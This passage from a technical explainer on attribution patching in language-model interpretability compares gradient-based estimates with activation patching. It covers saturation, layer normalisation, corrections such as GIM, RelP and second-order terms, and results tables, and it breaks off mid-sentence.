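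The direction of patching can also affect accuracy on real tasks. Kramár and colleagues tested an improved version of attribution patching on the indirect-object task in the open model Pythia-12B. It performed notably worse when they defined the true effects by denoising instead of noising, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

The estimate also depends on where in a component the researcher places the node. A neuron's input determines its output, so replacing either one has the same measured effect. But the estimates differ, because a gradient taken at the input passes through the neuron's nonlinear function. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the output, which makes the relation between the node and the metric closer to linear.

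### The procedure and its cost

For noising, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and cache the activation of every node.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, cache the activations again and compute the metric.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric and cache its gradient at every node.
4. For each node, subtract the clean activation from the corrupted one, multiply by the gradient number by number, and add up the products.
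5. Repeat for the other prompt pairs and average the scores.
6. Rank the nodes by the size of their scores and measure the top ones with activation patching.

For denoising, the backward pass starts from the corrupted run, and the subtraction in step 4 goes the other way.

A node may raise the metric on some prompts and lower it on others. If these effects nearly cancel, modest errors in the estimates can make the average in step 5 far too small. Kramár and colleagues found that such effects often cancel across the indirect-object prompts, so they take the absolute value of each score before averaging, although they define the true effect as the absolute value of the average. A node whose effects really do cancel will then rank too high, but step 6 corrects that.

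Steps 1 to 3 take about as long as four forward passes, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward one. Step 4 adds little time because it involves no matrix multiplication. The total time hardly depends on the number of nodes, so attribution patching saves more time over activation patching when the researcher divides the model into more nodes.

Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold speed-up for the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a prompt of 100 tokens. The model has 48 layers with 25 heads each, or 1,200 heads. Treating each head at each position as a separate node gives 120,000 nodes, each of which needs its own patched run, and dividing by four gives 30,000.

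He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together and then split only the important heads by position. The first step would take 1,200 runs, which is still 300 times the compute of attribution patching. For GPT-2 small, patching all 156 heads and MLPs takes 39 times the compute of attribution patching, but 156 runs of a small model are so quick that the saving hardly justifies the estimate's errors. Kramár and colleagues likewise suggest ordinary patching for whole layers, where there are few nodes and the approximation is more doubtful.

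Step 6 requires one more run per prompt pair for every node on the shortlist. According to Zhang and Wang, researchers in 2026 normally use approximations that need little compute for the broad search and reserve direct interventions for a short list of components.

### Why scores add up within a layer but not across layers

The heads in one attention layer run in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream. Write $\Delta_h$ for the change in the output of head *h* between the two prompts. Later components receive only the sum of the outputs, so a given change in the stream has the same effect whichever head produced it. All the heads in the layer therefore share one gradient *g*, and the score of the whole layer is

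$$\Big(\sum_h \Delta_h\Big) \cdot g = \sum_h \Delta_h \cdot g,$$

the sum of the heads' scores. For the same reason, the score of an MLP layer is the sum of its neurons' scores. A head's score over the whole prompt is likewise the sum of its scores at the individual positions. Nanda stores the product of change and gradient for every number in every activation, and adds up whichever ones make up the unit of interest. One set of passes thus gives scores for layers, heads and positions, whereas activation patching needs new runs for each.

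Scores from different layers do not add up in this way. Suppose a later node *B* copies an earlier node *A*, and the metric equals *B*. Both nodes are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The slope of the metric is 1 at both nodes, so each has a score of −1. The scores sum to −2, but patching both nodes together lowers the metric by only 1. The sum counts the same change twice, because *B* copies *A*. In a transformer, the score of a head in layer 7 already includes its influence through the heads in layer 8, and their scores include it again.

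Double counting can also occur within a layer. In GPT-2, the MLP receives what the attention heads in the same layer add to the residual stream, so their scores overlap. The scores of a head's values and its output also overlap. Summing scores is valid only for nodes that do not feed into one another. The scores must also be signed, because the absolute values of the heads' scores can add up to more than the absolute value of the layer's score.

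The convenient additivity of attribution scores comes from the linear approximation, not from the model. If two heads in a layer matter only in combination, the pair's score is still the sum of their separate scores. Nanda therefore considers the method badly suited to studying how several nodes work together.

### The same formula in pruning

Researchers had used this estimate years earlier to make neural networks smaller or faster. They needed to know how much the training loss would rise if they removed a component, which means setting its activation to zero. The change in activation is then the negative of the original activation, so the size of the estimate is |activation × gradient|.

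In *PerforatedCNNs*, Figurnov, Ibraimova and colleagues (2015) sped up image-recognition networks, which repeat the same computation at every position in an image. They skipped some positions and filled each gap with the value from the nearest computed position. To choose which positions to skip, they estimated each position's "impact" by multiplying its activations by their gradients, adding up the absolute values and averaging over the training set. Skipping positions in one layer changed the impacts in all the others, so they recalculated the scores as they went along.

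Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) independently arrived at nearly the same score in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. They removed whole feature maps, each of which is the output of one filter across an image. Their ideal criterion, which they called the oracle, was the change in loss from removing each map in turn. This is the pruning equivalent of activation patching, and it was too slow for the same reason. Each feature map needs its own evaluation, and the image classifier VGG-16 has 4,224 of them.

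Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, discarded the first-order term and kept the second-order term, on the grounds that training drives the gradient of the loss towards zero. Molchanov and colleagues defended the first-order term by arguing that the gradient is close to zero only on average. It can be large and of either sign on individual examples, and taking the absolute value before averaging stops these values from cancelling. This problem affects attribution patching less, because its metric is usually a logit difference on particular prompts, and the training objective doesn't require the gradient of that difference to be near zero.

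Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) applied the formula to attention heads in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable, equal to 1 when the head is present and 0 when it is absent, and differentiated the loss with respect to the mask. By the chain rule, this derivative is the dot product of the head's output and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. They could remove about 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% of those in BERT, starting with the lowest scores, before performance dropped noticeably.

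Michel and colleagues also pruned heads in order of their individually measured effects, but pruning by the gradient score gave better results. This does not show that the gradient score was more accurate than the measurements, because the measurements tracked changes in translation quality or accuracy, while the gradient was that of the loss. The effect of removing one head from an intact model may also poorly predict the effect of removing many. Researchers still use the score for pruning. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) combines it with a measure of how widely each head spreads its attention, because heads with very different attention patterns can receive similar scores.

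Nanda's attribution patching compares an activation with its value on a matched prompt, instead of with zero as in pruning. As in activation patching, this removes whatever the two prompts have in common. It also usually makes the change in activation smaller, so a linear estimate tends to be more accurate.

Nanda also applied the version with zeros to individual attention weights. Multiplying each weight by its gradient on a single prompt estimates how much that connection between two positions contributes. On the indirect-object task, ranking the heads by their largest such score immediately identified many of the heads already known to matter. Connections to irrelevant tokens often had large weights but small gradients, so they scored low. The technique needs no corrupted prompt and works on any text, but it also picks up general-purpose components whose effects a matched prompt would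 cancel, such as heads that help the model predict that a name comes next.

### How well the estimates matched in GPT-2 small

Nanda compared estimated and measured effects on the indirect-object task, patching clean activations into the corrupted run. The two agreed well for individual heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the outputs of whole attention layers and every MLP except the first. Scoring the heads separately at each position gave much the same result, and the estimates recovered the broad outline of the known circuit. Agreement was poor for the first MLP and the residual stream.

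Nanda mainly attributes the poor estimates for the residual stream to the size of the change. A linear estimate is most accurate for small changes, and because of layer normalisation, what counts as small depends on the size of the rest of the stream. A single head usually contributes a small part of the stream, but patching the stream itself replaces everything at that position. It may also change many features at once, and a linear estimate leaves out any interactions between them. Nanda had expected nearly perfect estimates for the stream close to the output, where little computation remains, but layer normalisation made them inaccurate there too.

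Nanda explains the first MLP differently. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, and he thinks the first MLP compensates by providing a second, more useful embedding for later layers to read. An embedding identifies one of about 50,000 tokens. There may be no meaningful path from the vector for "John" to the vector for "Mary", in which case the slope at one is little help in estimating the metric at the other.

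*RelP* (2025), which proposes a modified backward pass, later compared attribution patching with activation patching on 100 indirect-object prompts in eight models. It reports the same two weak spots in GPT-2 large and Pythia-410M. The Pythia models use separate matrices to embed tokens and compute logits, so the shared matrix cannot fully explain the weak spot at the first MLP.

In Nanda's experiment, attribution patching gave a wrong estimate of the backup heads' effect. These heads change their attention when the name movers fail, and the changes largely cancel over the full step from corrupted to clean. The slope at the starting point does not reflect this cancellation, so attribution patching tends to flag the backup heads as important. This error is arguably useful to a researcher looking for every component involved.

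This was one task in one small model, and the known circuit relies mainly on attention heads. Nanda expected worse results for behaviours that depend on a few MLPs, for nodes early in a long chain of computation, and for attention weights that start near zero or one, where the softmax is almost flat. He expected the best results for small patches near the end of a circuit. The results depend on the node's distance from the metric rather than from the model's output, so he suggested using an internal quantity, such as the activation of a neuron that researchers already understand, as the metric for tracing what comes before it.

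The choice of metric seemed to make little difference to attribution patching when Kramár and colleagues compared three metrics on the indirect-object task in Pythia-12B. They point out that the logit difference might have favoured the method because it is linear in the final logits.

Good agreement in one model does not guarantee it in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For changes involving directions, the measured effect was negative, but attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change. For the other changes, the estimates were reasonable in early layers and increasingly too small in later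 ones. Nanda's expectation that estimates improve towards the output did not hold here, although the study patched whole layers, which are large nodes.

### Scores as hypotheses

Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them. It narrows a huge number of candidates to a set that slower methods can test. Researchers can also apply it repeatedly. If a behaviour requires several nodes together, a researcher who knows some of them can patch those into the corrupted run and recompute the scores. A node that had no visible effect alone may then stand out. Each change alters the gradients, so every round needs new passes, but this still takes much less compute than patching each remaining node.

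Nanda also argues that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching fails too, which is true in some cases. If the output requires both *A* and *B*, restoring *A* alone in a corrupted run does nothing, so an estimate of zero is correct. But his own results for the residual stream show that the approximation adds failures of its own, at least for large nodes. Activation patching there showed clearly that the information about the repeated name stays at the position of the second "John" until around layers 7 and 8, then moves to the final position. The attribution patching estimates for the same patches were poor, and Nanda could make out only the gist of this movement from them.

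Such failures matter most when they underestimate a node's effect. A node with a large effect that scores close to zero never reaches the shortlist, so the researcher won't find it by measuring the top-ranked nodes. A node that scores too high only wastes one run per prompt pair, because the researcher measures it and finds that its effect is small.

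## Saturated attention and other local nonlinearities

Saturation is the simplest reason attribution patching can miss an important node. A function is saturated where it is nearly flat, so its gradient there is close to zero even though a big enough change in the input would still change the output a lot. If a node feeds straight into such a function, and its clean activation is in a flat region but its corrupted activation is outside it, activation patching can measure a large effect while attribution patching gives a score near zero. Kramár and colleagues identify this as a common source of false negatives, nodes with a large measured effect that the estimate ranks low.

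Nanda counts five nonlinear steps in a transformer: the softmax that produces attention weights, the neurons' activation function, the multiplication of values by attention weights, layer normalisation, and the final softmax over the vocabulary. Several of these have flat regions. A small change in input barely affects an attention weight close to zero or one, or a GELU neuron whose input is strongly negative. The log probability of a token also flattens once the model is confident of it, but the logit difference avoids this because it is computed before the final softmax.

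### Attention weights near zero or one

Take a head at one position, and let $s_j$ be its attention score for position *j*, meaning the number that goes into the softmax. The attention weight is $A_j = e^{s_j} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$. If an experimenter patches only the key at position *j*, the other scores stay fixed, and the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between zero and one:

$$A_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_j - c)}}, \qquad c = \log \sum_{k \neq j} e^{s_k}.$$

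The constant *c* is the score at which position *j* would receive half of the attention. The slope of the curve is $A_j(1 - A_j)$, which is 0.25 at *c* and approaches zero at both ends. The table gives scores relative to *c* and compares the true change in the attention weight with the change predicted from the slope at the starting point.

| Score before patching | Score after patching | True change in weight | Predicted change |
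|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −6 | −0.88 | −0.84 |
| −6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Moving the score from −6 to 2 raises the head's attention to the position from almost zero to most of the total, but the estimate of this change is too small by a factor of about 45. The reverse patch starts from a steeper part of the curve, and the estimate is nearly right. Reversing the patch does not help if the score moves from one flat end to the other, because the slope is tiny at both. In the last row, the score moves into a flat region, and the estimated change in the attention weight is 2, although the weight cannot exceed 1.

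Keys and queries are the nodes most prone to this error. A researcher can avoid a neuron's own nonlinear function by using the neuron's output as the node. But a key or query affects the rest of the model only through the softmax, so the researcher has to handle the softmax explicitly.

### The query–key correction

The correction that Kramár and colleagues propose computes the softmax exactly and uses the linear approximation only for what comes after it. For queries, the procedure is:

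1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and cache every query.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and cache the keys and attention weights.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric and cache its gradient with respect to each attention weight.
4. For each query, combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax. This gives the attention weights that the head would have if an experimenter patched that query.
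5. Subtract the clean weights, multiply each difference by its gradient, and add up the products.

For a query at position *i*, the corrected score is therefore

$$\hat{I}_{Q} = \sum_j \big(A^{\text{patched}}_{ij} - A^{\text{clean}}_{ij}\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}}.$$

For a key, the correction also has to recompute the attention weights for several queries and add up the results, because the queries at the key's own position and at every later position all read it. Suppose a single query reads the key in the first row of the table, and moving attention to position *j* from elsewhere raises the metric by 2 per unit of weight. The ordinary attribution score is then about 0.04, and the corrected score is about 1.76.

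The naive calculation for keys takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt length, since every key changes the weights of many queries over many positions. But changing one key leaves the weights on all other positions in the same proportions to one another, so the new weight on that key's position determines all the others. A calculation that uses this fact takes time proportional to the square of the prompt length, as attention itself does. The correction for all keys and queries together takes less compute than two forward passes, on top of the roughly four that attribution patching already needs.

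Kramár and colleagues tested the correction on Pythia-12B with a single prompt pair about which country a city is in, using Barcelona in the clean prompt and Beijing in the corrupted one. They plotted each attention node's rank by measured effect against its rank by attribution score. Without the correction, the plot contained many pronounced false negatives, especially among keys and queries. Many of these were nodes where patching greatly changed an attention weight, as expected if saturation caused them. The correction removed a large share of the false negatives. A further change to the backward pass, intended for pathways whose effects cancel, helped comparatively little on this prompt pair.

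The colour pattern in such a plot is only circumstantial evidence for saturation, because a patch that changes attention a lot is also more likely to have a large effect. The improvement from the correction is stronger evidence, because the correction changes only how the softmax is handled. Values and head outputs enter the computation after the softmax, so they do not need the correction.

MLPs can cause the same problem for the nodes that feed into them. Fully patching a head may activate a neuron whose input on the clean prompt lies in the flat part of GELU. To measure how much one node affects a particular neuron, Kramár and colleagues suggest estimating the change in the neuron's input, passing it through GELU exactly, and multiplying the resulting change in output by the gradient. This adds no multiplications when the receiving node is a single neuron, but it takes much more computation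 when the receiving node is a whole MLP layer.

All these corrections fix the linear approximation only at the first nonlinear step after the node. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in attribution patching arises further downstream.

### Why layer normalisation spoils large patches

Layer normalisation has no flat region like that of a sigmoid, but its gradient is zero in one direction. Once the layer has subtracted the mean, it rescales the stream vector *x* to a fixed length. Apart from constants, this is the map from *x* to *x*/|*x*|. If *x* changes by a small amount δ, the output changes by approximately

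$$\frac{1}{|x|}\big(\delta - (\delta \cdot \hat{x})\,\hat{x}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{x}{|x|}.$$

The subtraction removes the part of δ that points along *x*, because stretching *x* increases its length by the same factor and the division cancels the change exactly. A change at right angles to *x* has no first-order effect on the length, so it passes through as if the layer divided by a constant.

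This hardly matters for a single head or neuron. Two vectors in a space of several hundred dimensions are usually close to perpendicular unless something makes them correlate, and Nanda points out that most of the residual stream has nothing to do with any one circuit. The gradient therefore discards very little of the change.

Patching the whole residual stream is different because the patch removes the stream's clean contents. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, one supporting "Mary" and the other "John", and the metric is the first minus the second after normalisation. The clean stream is (1, 0) and the corrupted stream is (0, 1), so the patch lowers the metric from 1 to −1, an effect of −2. The loss of the first coordinate lies along the clean stream, where the gradient is zero, so the attribution score includes only the gain in the second coordinate and is −1. This is why the estimates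 for the residual stream were poor even near the output.

One remedy is to freeze the normalisation factor by treating |*x*| as a constant during the backward pass. In the example, this gives the correct score, −2. But the method assumes that the patched stream has about the same length as the original. If the corrupted stream were (0.5, 0), normalisation would restore it to (1, 0) and the true effect would be zero. The ordinary gradient gives zero, while the frozen version gives −0.5.

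Kramár and colleagues compared the two approximations geometrically in a toy model consisting only of the normalisation step. Freezing gave a smaller error when the clean and corrupted vectors had the same length. It also did better, except in some unusual cases, when the angle between them exceeded 60 degrees, but it often did worse when the vectors were close together. They conclude that freezing will probably help with residual-stream patches but generally won't help with the small nodes that attribution patching is mostly used for. Nanda adds the condition that the model must not use the normalisation itself to compute something useful, and he considers it an open question whether models do.

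In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 models. They replaced the divisor with a fixed number, one normalisation step at a time, and fine-tuned the models to adapt. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as before, with validation loss rising by only 0.03 for GPT-2 XL. Attribution patching estimates did not improve significantly in these models, though they should have if layer normalisation were the main obstacle. The fine-tuned models differ internally from the originals, but the result suggests that most of the error in GPT-2 comes from other nonlinearities.

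Baroni and colleagues also measured how much freezing the factor distorts a simpler quantity, the direct effect of each attention head on the logit of the correct token. In the original GPT-2 small, the estimate with a frozen factor was off by 49% of the average size of the effect. They compared this estimate with the effect of removing a head's output completely, which can change the length of the stream more than replacing the output with its value on a matched prompt. Even so, freezing the factor can clearly cause substantial errors for small nodes.

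### Softmax redistribution and GIM

The gradient of an attention score can also vanish when no attention weight is near zero or one. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weight on position *k*. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

Saturation makes this small because either $A_j$ or all the other weights are close to zero. It is also small if the positions that receive most of the attention all have the same effect on the metric, since the differences $g_j - g_k$ are then zero (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*).

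In their example, a head splits its attention equally between two positions with value 1 and gives none to a third position with value 0. Greatly lowering the attention score of one of the first two positions makes the softmax shift that position's weight to the other, so the head's output is still 1. The output falls only if both scores are lowered. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair.

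In this example, unlike in saturation, activation patching on either score alone also finds no effect, so an attribution score of zero is correct. This is an instance of the "or" pattern, in which noising one node at a time misses both nodes. A researcher may instead want to measure the effect of changing several attention scores together.

Edin and colleagues developed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to estimate this joint effect. It changes three rules of the backward pass and leaves the forward pass alone:

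- **Softmax:** GIM recomputes the attention weights at a higher temperature, dividing every score by 2 before taking the softmax, and uses the flatter weights to calculate the gradient. With scores of 0, 0 and −6, the weight on the third position rises from 0.1% to 2.4%. Positions with different effects on the metric then count for more, so the differences in the formula no longer all vanish.
- **Layer normalisation:** GIM freezes the normalisation factor.
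- **Multiplication:** Where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied, GIM halves the gradient. If an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the ordinary gradient predicts a loss of 360, because it credits the input once through the query and again through the key.

The halving is exact in this example, where the patch replaces the entire input. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that it is too coarse for a single component, which may affect the query much more than the key. They also chose the softmax rule by experiment instead of deriving it from the joint effect.

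To measure how common this redundancy is, they examined the most important 1% of attention weights in several language models. They counted a case as redundant when at least two positions each received more than 1% of the attention and had nearly equal gradients. Every input contained such cases, with averages between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset, though the exact counts also depend on the thresholds. In these cases, ablating the two largest attention scores together had a bigger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone.

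*MIB* builds circuits of different sizes from each method's edge scores and measures how much of the model's performance they retain. GIM scored higher on average (2.13) than ordinary attribution patching on edges (0.93) and the best earlier method with results on every task (1.56). On a second measure, which ignores the sign of the scores, GIM did about as well as that earlier method.

On the indirect-object task, GIM scored higher than activation-patching each edge separately in Qwen-2.5 (2.02 to 1.21) and slightly lower in GPT-2 (2.24 to 2.30). An approximation of single-edge effects should not normally beat the effects themselves. GIM probably did so in Qwen-2.5 because testing a circuit means removing many edges at once, which is closer to the joint effect GIM is designed to estimate. For the effects of individual heads, Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than attribution patching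 on nearly every task they tried.

The new softmax rule seems to contribute less than the other two. Edin and colleagues used GIM to score input words and measured how far the model's prediction fell when they removed the highest-scoring ones. For Gemma-2 2B on yes-or-no questions, full GIM scored 0.59, compared with 0.53 without the softmax rule, 0.37 without the frozen normalisation factor, and 0.09 without the halving. The order was similar for most of the other models and datasets.

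### RelP and the relevance rules

*RelP* also changes the backward pass, but still estimates the effect of patching one node. Its score, relevance patching (RelP), multiplies the change in a node's activation by a coefficient instead of by the gradient. The coefficient is computed with the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, which explains a network's prediction by dividing the output among the components of each layer so that the total stays the same. RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching.

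In GPT-2 and Pythia, RelP differs from ordinary backpropagation in only two rules. The first freezes the normalisation factor. The second applies to the activation function, GELU, which multiplies its input *a* by Φ(*a*), a number between zero and one that rises with *a*. RelP treats Φ(*a*) as a constant. Models such as Qwen2 and Gemma 2 also multiply two signals inside each MLP, and RelP halves the gradient through that product, as GIM does.

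The GELU rule matters because the true slope can give an estimate the wrong sign. GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, and its slope at −1 is about −0.08. If a patch moves a neuron's input from −1 to 1, the output rises by 1.00. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.17, while RelP predicts a rise of 0.32, which is far too small but has the right sign. RelP still fails under saturation. At an input of −3, Φ(*a*) is only 0.001, so if a patch moved the input from −3 to 2, RelP, like the gradient, would miss nearly all of the change.

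The table gives the correlation of each method's scores with activation patching on the indirect-object task. AtP stands for attribution patching.

| Model | MLP outputs, AtP | MLP outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, AtP | Attention outputs, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
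| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

The largest gain was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, where the correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP. RelP also gave better estimates for the residual stream in every model. For attention outputs, attribution patching was usually good already, and in GPT-2 small it was slightly better than RelP. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP improved all three kinds of estimate, but its correlations were lower than in any other model, between 0.55 and 0.62.

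These results cast doubt on Nanda's suggestion that estimates for the first MLP of GPT-2 small are poor because no meaningful path connects the vectors for two different names. RelP is also linear in the change of activation, yet its estimates for that MLP were much closer to the measured effects. The problem may therefore be the particular slope given by the gradient. The comparison applied RelP's rules for normalisation and GELU together, so it can't show which one improved the estimates. GELU may matter more, since attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate in models without layer normalisation.

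A high correlation can hide individual failures, because a few nodes with very large effects can dominate it. The comparison also left out keys and queries, where saturated attention distorts the estimates most. RelP used no special rule for attention in any of these models, so it backpropagates through the softmax as usual and is affected by the same flat regions. *RelP* suggests that better rules for attention might improve the estimates further.

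## Curvature in the rest of the network

The query–key correction still uses a linear approximation for everything after the first nonlinear step. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attribution patching works well in practice, but warn that first-order approximations are sometimes poor. They list efficient, accurate attribution as an open problem. Zhang and Wang address this by calculating the largest term that the linear approximation omits.

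### The quadratic term and the remainder

Let *f(a)* again be the metric as a function of a node's activation *a*, and let δ be the change that the patch makes. The error of attribution patching is then

$$f(a+\delta) - f(a) - \delta \cdot \nabla f(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

*H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the numbers in the activation. Each entry gives the rate at which one first derivative changes as one of the numbers changes. Multiplying *H* by δ gives the Hessian-vector product, which describes how the whole gradient changes as the activation moves along the patch. The dot product of that vector with δ gives the change in slope along the patch. The factor of one half appears because the slope changes gradually, so on average it differs from the starting slope by half the total change.

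The remainder Φ is at most *L*|δ|³/6 in size, where *L* is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian changes along the patch. Halving the patch divides the quadratic term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight, so the quadratic term dominates if the patch is small enough. Zhang and Wang estimated *L* for attention heads from the Hessian at three points along each patch. The resulting bound held for 82% of head–prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It can fail because the three points may miss where the Hessian changes fastest. In GPT-2, the typical estimate of *L* fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, which fits Nanda's expectation that attribution patching becomes more accurate towards the output. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend.

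### Correcting the estimate in one step or several

The Hessian of an activation with 768 numbers has almost 590,000 entries, but the correction does not require computing them all. Backpropagation first gives the gradient. The program then treats the dot product of the gradient and δ as a new metric and runs a second backward pass from it, which gives the Hessian-vector product directly. The one-step correction adds the quadratic term to the attribution score:

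$$\hat{I}_{1} = \delta \cdot \nabla f(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta.$$

In the earlier example with the metric $a_1^2 + a_2$, this changes the noising estimate from −3 to −2 and the denoising estimate from 1 to 2. Both corrected estimates are exact because the metric's third derivatives are zero.

If the curvature changes a lot along the patch, a single step can overshoot. The multi-step correction divides the patch into *K* equal parts, moves the activation to the start of each part, recomputes the gradient and the Hessian-vector product there, and adds up the corrected estimates. This reduces the upper bound on the remaining error by a factor of *K*².

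Zhang and Wang also use the quadratic term as a warning. Their reliability score is its size relative to the attribution score:

$$R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\delta \cdot \nabla f(a)|}.$$

A score near zero means the correction would barely change the estimate, while a score of 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate and could cancel it.

In one example of how these quantities can behave, the metric is a single attention weight and the patch moves the attention score between −6 and 2, where a score of 0 gives a weight of one half.

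| | Score moves from −6 to 2 | Score moves from 2 to −6 |
|---|---|---|
| True change in weight | 0.88 | −0.88 |
| Attribution score | 0.02 | −0.84 |
| One-step correction | 0.10 | −3.40 |
| Four-step correction | 0.95 | −0.92 |
| Reliability score | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Starting from −6, both the slope and the curvature are tiny, so the one-step correction recovers little of the effect. Starting from 2, the attribution score is nearly right, but the one-step correction assumes the curve keeps bending the same way and predicts an impossible change of −3.40. Four steps work reasonably well in both directions. The reliability score is high in both cases, although the attribution score is bad only when starting from −6.

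### Results for attention heads and neurons

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on attention heads and MLP units in models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1), with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure is the mean absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest effects under activation patching, divided by the range of the measured effects. The table gives this error as a percentage for some of the tasks. Integrated gradients, explained below, averages ten gradients taken along the patch.

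| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 | 24.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run | 30.56 |
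| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 41.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | not run | 89.50 |

On the indirect-object task, five steps removed most of the error in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error of attribution patching, and five steps gave an error only slightly below attribution patching's. Zhang and Wang attribute the failure of the single step to patches too large for a local expansion, as in the right-hand column of the attention example.

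Factual recall remained poorly estimated in every model Zhang and Wang tried. The choice of prompts may be partly responsible. They corrupted prompts for factual recall and the greater-than task by replacing one early token with a random one from the vocabulary, whereas they swapped names for the indirect-object task. But the corrections also help with more natural changes. When Zhang and Wang replaced one landmark with another in factual prompts, the one-step correction lowered the average error over all heads by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia-410M.

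The metric was the log probability of the correct token, which adds the curvature of the final softmax. This probably matters less, because for neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, attribution patching had an error of 40.9% with log probability and 38.9% with the logit difference.

For most heads, attribution patching was already accurate. The median relative error over all heads was between 4% and 8% in each of four models, and the one-step correction lowered it to about 1% or less. The large errors in the table are therefore for the few heads that matter most. For example, head 4.11 in GPT-2 small ranked 7th of 144 by measured effect on the indirect-object task but 27th by attribution score, because attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 when the measured effect was 0.765. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability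 score of 1.32 would have flagged it.

Zhang and Wang tested the score as a detector of relative errors above 50%, using 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 89% of the bad estimates (recall), but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were bad (precision). At these rates, the score would flag about 400 of 1,000 components, about 144 of them correctly, and miss about 18 bad estimates. Many of the mistakes involve components that have small effects. Within each of the top three quartiles of effect size, the score ranked an unreliable estimate above a reliable one more than 97% of the time.

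Such a warning would be useful because the accuracy of attribution patching varies widely between models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, estimated and measured effects correlated at 0.946 in the robot-control model GR00T N1.7, but some estimates had the wrong sign in the study's other model, π0.5.

Zhang and Wang propose computing attribution scores for every component, using a reliability score to flag the doubtful ones, and correcting only those. They report that this captures 97% of the benefit of correcting every component with 28% of the compute. But the reliability score requires the same Hessian-vector product as the one-step correction, so a researcher who has computed a component's reliability score already has its one-step correction. Flagging saves compute only if the flagged components then get a slower correction, such as the multi-step one.

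### How much of the error is local

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the downstream network and that local fixes are therefore "structurally incomplete". They are right in principle, because a method that corrects one nonlinear step cannot remove curvature that arises later, but the amount of error this leaves depends on the node.

Their direct evidence compares the second derivative of an MLP neuron's activation function, *g″(z)*, with the second derivative of the metric with respect to the neuron's input *z*. The two curvatures differed by factors of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Using ½*g″(z)*δ² as the correction produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

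This comparison is unfair to local corrections. If *m* is the metric as a function of the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

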